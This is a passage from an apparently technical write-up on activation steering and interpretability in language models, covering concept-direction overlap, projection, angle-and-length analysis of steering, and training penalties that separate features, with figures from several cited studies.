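| Random, length 2, cosine 0.3 with war | +0.6 | Any vector with this overlap has the effect |
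| Random, length 2, perpendicular to war | 0 | Any large change disturbs the answer |

If the overlap is responsible, 2v_F and 0.6v_W should change the answer by similar amounts, and 2v_F′ should change it no more than a perpendicular random vector does. The projected vector v_F′ raises the freedom reading by only 0.91 per unit of α, instead of 1. Dividing it by 0.91 fixes this and gives the same vector as the corrected probe b_F.

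Random directions are a lenient control. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, turned steered activations by about 11 degrees without changing their length or their cosine with the steered concept. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, increased on average by 15–21% for random turns, 20–23% for turns towards concepts from other datasets, and 32–43% for turns towards the directions in which activations vary most. Each average covers only two to four combinations of model and dataset, but the results are a good reason to include the directions of unrelated real concepts among the controls.

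### Overlap predicts side effects

In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) carried out the first half of such a test on many pairs of concepts. They used the embedding matrix, which holds each token's vector before the first layer. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and soft–hard, they took ten pairs of opposites, scaled the difference between the two vectors in each pair to length 1, and averaged the results.

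They then moved each of 301 words along one scale and asked the model about another. For example, they moved "winter" towards "beautiful" and asked whether the model associated it more with "kind" or "cruel". Each step was 35% of the length of the word's vector, which they then rescaled to its original length. If a word starts out perpendicular to both scales, this raises its cosine with the steered scale to 0.33. If the two scales have a cosine of 0.3 with each other, the word's cosine with the other scale rises to about 0.10.

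The side effects grew roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two scales. In Gemma-3-1B, steering along one scale changed the answers on the most closely aligned scales by about 10 percentage points on average. The effects were smaller in the 12B and 27B versions but still grew with the cosine. The pattern was similar but somewhat weaker in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

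Earlier studies had mostly treated such side effects as random, so it is useful to know that the angle between two directions can predict them. But Kozlowski and colleagues did not repeat the steering with the shared part removed. Scales that people associate with each other also had higher cosines (the correlation with survey responses was 0.76). A model's later layers could therefore link beauty to kindness even if the two directions in the embedding matrix were perpendicular. Steering with the projected vector from the test above would help to show whether the side effects come from the shared part or from these later layers.

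### What projection takes away

Suppose freedom and war overlap only because both have a political component, s. Let u be the part specific to freedom and w the part specific to war, with u, w and s all perpendicular and of length 1. A cosine of 0.3 then requires

v_F = 0.84u + 0.55s

v_W = 0.84w + 0.55s

Projecting war out of freedom gives

v_F′ = 0.84u − 0.25w + 0.38s

The new vector, v_F′, has lost 30% of the political component, although politics is part of what freedom means in these texts. It has also gained a component pointing away from what is specific to war. Steering with v_F′ could therefore make a text less political and more peaceful than steering with v_F, and a researcher might mistake this for the effect of "pure" freedom. Projecting v_F out of v_W instead would leave v_F unchanged but distort v_W.

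Projection can also remove the war direction from the activation h itself, which gives h − (h · v_W)v_W. In the running example, with freedom at 1.0 and war at 0.8, this lowers the war reading to zero and the freedom reading from 1.24, an overestimate, to 0.91, an underestimate.

Kozlowski and colleagues provide some evidence that overlap carries useful meaning. They compared the positions of words on the 28 scales with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people, and found correlations from 0.3 to 0.7. They then whitened the space, rescaling it so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction, and the average correlation fell by about 20%. Park and colleagues' causal inner product applies the same rescaling to unembedding vectors. The evidence is limited because whitening changes the whole space, which is much more drastic than removing the overlap between two concepts, and because agreement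 with a survey is only one measure of meaning.

### Angle and length

The strength α is a poor measure of the dose, because adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva separate the two. Let x be an activation with length r, s a steering direction of length 1, and c the cosine between them. Then

x = r(c s + √(1 − c²) v)

where v is a unit vector for everything in x that is perpendicular to s. After adding αs,

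new length = √(r² + 2αrc + α²)

new cosine = (rc + α) / new length

For r = 10 and c = 0.1, adding 5s raises the cosine to 0.52 and the length to 11.6. For r = 20 and the same starting cosine, it raises the cosine only to 0.33. To bring every token to the same cosine γ, α has to vary from token to token:

α = r(γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

Aparin and Gaintseva studied the concepts of truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first tested whether the direction or the length of the activations carries the concept. On one sentiment dataset, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 92.5% accurate with the raw activations, 92.4% after scaling them to the same length, and 53.4% with the length alone. The other models and datasets had the same pattern, so for these concepts nearly all the usable information is in the direction.

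An activation's length still affects the quality of the text. The researchers rotated activations to a chosen cosine similarity, then either kept the original length or multiplied it by 1.2.

| Cosine after steering | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, length × 1.2 | Gain on the steered task, original / × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 / 0.8 points |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 / 6.0 points |
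| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 / 7.3 points |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 / 4.8 points |

The perplexities are multiples of the unsteered model's perplexity, averaged. Lengthening the vector helps at high strengths, but a model with 83.5 times its normal perplexity is still useless. Most of the gain on the task occurs by a cosine of 0.3, so a test of freedom and war should stay in that range and report perplexity alongside the war reading. At 0.7, a wrong answer about war would be weak evidence of interference, because the model predicts text badly in general.

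Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more room for the other content the model needs. This is hard to reconcile with how Llama and Qwen work. Each of their attention layers and MLPs rescales its input to a standard length before using it, so the vector's length doesn't affect what the next layer computes. A longer vector does, however, make everything that later layers add to it relatively smaller. The experiments steered at only one depth, three quarters of the way through each model, so they can't show whether this effect is the reason.

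### Training features to be nearly perpendicular

A researcher can also build the separation in during training. *Superposition Without Interference?* describes an SAE with a penalty on overlap:

loss = |x̂ − x| / |x| + λ Σᵢ<ⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ)²

Here x is an activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and each d is the direction of one feature. The SAE had 65,536 features, with 20 active at a time. To save computation, each training step applied the penalty to only 1,024 randomly chosen features. The researchers placed the SAE after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, so that all information passed through it. They then froze the feature directions and fine-tuned the rest of the model on mathematical word problems.

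The paper also derives an upper limit on the gap between the intended and actual effects of changing a feature. Under its assumptions, the limit is proportional to the average squared cosine between features. One assumption is that the model reads each feature along the feature's own direction, so the gap could be smaller in a model with corrected probes.

To test the features, the researchers switched off the feature for a male first name wherever it was active and switched on the feature for another name, in 3,960 combinations of names and problems. The new name appeared in 74.9% of the solutions with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy did not change significantly, but this is a weak test of side effects because the answer to a word problem doesn't depend on the name of the person in it.

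A stricter measure is the share of the original solution's tokens that reappear in the same order after the swap.

| Penalty λ | New name appears | Original solution that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 76.3% |
| 10⁻⁶ | between the two | 74.6% |
| 10⁻⁵ | between the two | 73.0% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 74.9% | 77.3% |

The overlap between features fell at every step, but the two weaker penalties preserved less of the original solution than no penalty did, and the strongest preserved only one percentage point more. The evidence that nearly perpendicular features make swaps succeed more often is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduce side effects.

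The training took 24 hours on four large graphics processors. The comparison model also contained an SAE, so the experiment does not measure how much the SAE itself reduces performance.

### Reserving a place for one concept

Instead of separating every feature, a researcher can isolate a few important concepts. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, choose a concept's direction before training begins. Their method scales each internal vector to length 1, written ẑ, and adds three terms to the loss:

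- Anchoring, 1 − ẑ · v, pulls labelled examples of the concept towards the chosen direction v.
- Repulsion, the sum of ẑᵢ² over the reserved dimensions, pushes all examples out of those dimensions.
- Separation, the average of (ẑ⁽ⁱ⁾ · ẑ⁽ʲ⁾)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of examples, stops the vectors from crowding together. The large exponent means that only very close pairs matter.

They tested it on small autoencoders that compress colours into four or five dimensions, with red as the anchored concept. About 83 labels among 96,064 training examples were enough to place it. With anchoring but no repulsion, projecting out the red direction raised the error for red from 0 to 0.28 and left the other listed colours intact. Deleting the weights for that dimension, however, damaged both red (0.33) and cyan (0.34), probably because cyan, the opposite of red on the colour wheel, occupied the other end of the same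 dimension. (The printed projection formula would erase cyan too, so the projection presumably acted only on activations that pointed towards red.)

After Fraser and Wielopolski added repulsion, deleting the dimension removed red (0.34) and left cyan unchanged. The risk of deleting an opposite concept along with the target also applies to a freedom direction with captivity at its other end.

The drawback is that no other concept can use the reserved dimension. The model here has only five dimensions. A language model has thousands, so reserving one would take up a small fraction of them, but it could not reserve one for every concept. A second limitation is that the reported errors come from the most selective of the best models in 60 training runs.

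The same approach can place a concept in a small transformer. In one experiment, a model with 64-dimensional activations learned equations such as "red + blue = purple", with about 0.12% of the training lines labelled. Anchoring alone also pulled other colours towards the red direction. Adding repulsion restored the separation, and accuracy stayed within 0.02 of the unanchored model's. The experiment did not suppress red, so it is still unknown whether doing so would leave the other colours intact.

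### Penalising features that are active together

The penalties so far act on the positions of vectors. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, instead penalises units whose activity is correlated:

L = λ · 1/(C(C − 1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ Rᵢⱼ²

C is the number of units and Rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the activity of units i and j across tokens. In terms of Costa and Tolooshams' formula, this targets co-activation rather than the cosine. Two units can still be active together, since a correlation of zero only means that they coincide as often as they would by chance.

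Oskin trained a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters, in which each MLP unit combines two values between 0 and 1 into "A and B" or "A and not B".

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between units, ignoring sign | 0.51 | 0.016 |
| Later units that read a concept | 21 | 1.4 |
| Inputs needed to describe a unit | 2 | 15 |
| Units to edit for one concept | 562 | 1 |
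| Units that respond clearly to their input | 78% | 62% |

Side effects of an edit were measured as the change in next-word probabilities where the edited units were inactive. As edits got stronger, these side effects grew from 0.002 to 0.014 in the ordinary version but stayed near 0.0001 in the decorrelated version. Accuracy on a standard word-prediction test was 23.9% with the decorrelation penalty and 23.2% without it.

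The drawback of the penalty is that the model loses units that several concepts could share. A unit for political struggle, for example, could be useful in passages about freedom and in passages about war, but the penalty discourages it because it would be active alongside the units for both. Oskin suspects that a model without shared units might be worse at combining familiar concepts in new ways, but none of his tests measured this. He also trained each version with only one random seed, so small differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

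### Perpendicular concepts can still interact

None of these methods guarantees independence later in the model. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(freedom + war − 1), like the neurons in Hänni and colleagues' design, and the two concept directions are perpendicular:

Without war, raising freedom from 0 to 1 leaves the unit at 0.

With war at 1, raising freedom from 0 to 1 raises the unit from 0 to 1.

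The effect of the concept "freedom" depends on the concept "war" even though their directions do not overlap. Oskin built a unit with this kind of dependence by installing directions for "king" and "France" as its two inputs. The unit's activity reached 0.35 when a text contained both concepts and was exactly 0 when either was missing.

Rescaling causes a less useful kind of dependence. Suppose an activation contains 3 units of war and 4 units of other, perpendicular content, so its length is 5. Rescaling it to length 1 gives a war reading of 0.6. Adding 5 units of freedom, perpendicular to both, before rescaling increases the length to 7.1 and lowers the war reading to 0.42. A random perpendicular vector of the same length would lower it by the same amount, so the causal test needs one as a control.

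To detect an interaction between freedom and war, a researcher can steer with neither direction, with each one alone, and with both, then calculate

interaction = both − freedom alone − war alone + neither

For the ReLU unit, starting with both concepts at 0, this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If the effects added up, it would be 0. The calculation should use logits, because softmax can make the effects on probabilities interact even when the effects on logits only add.
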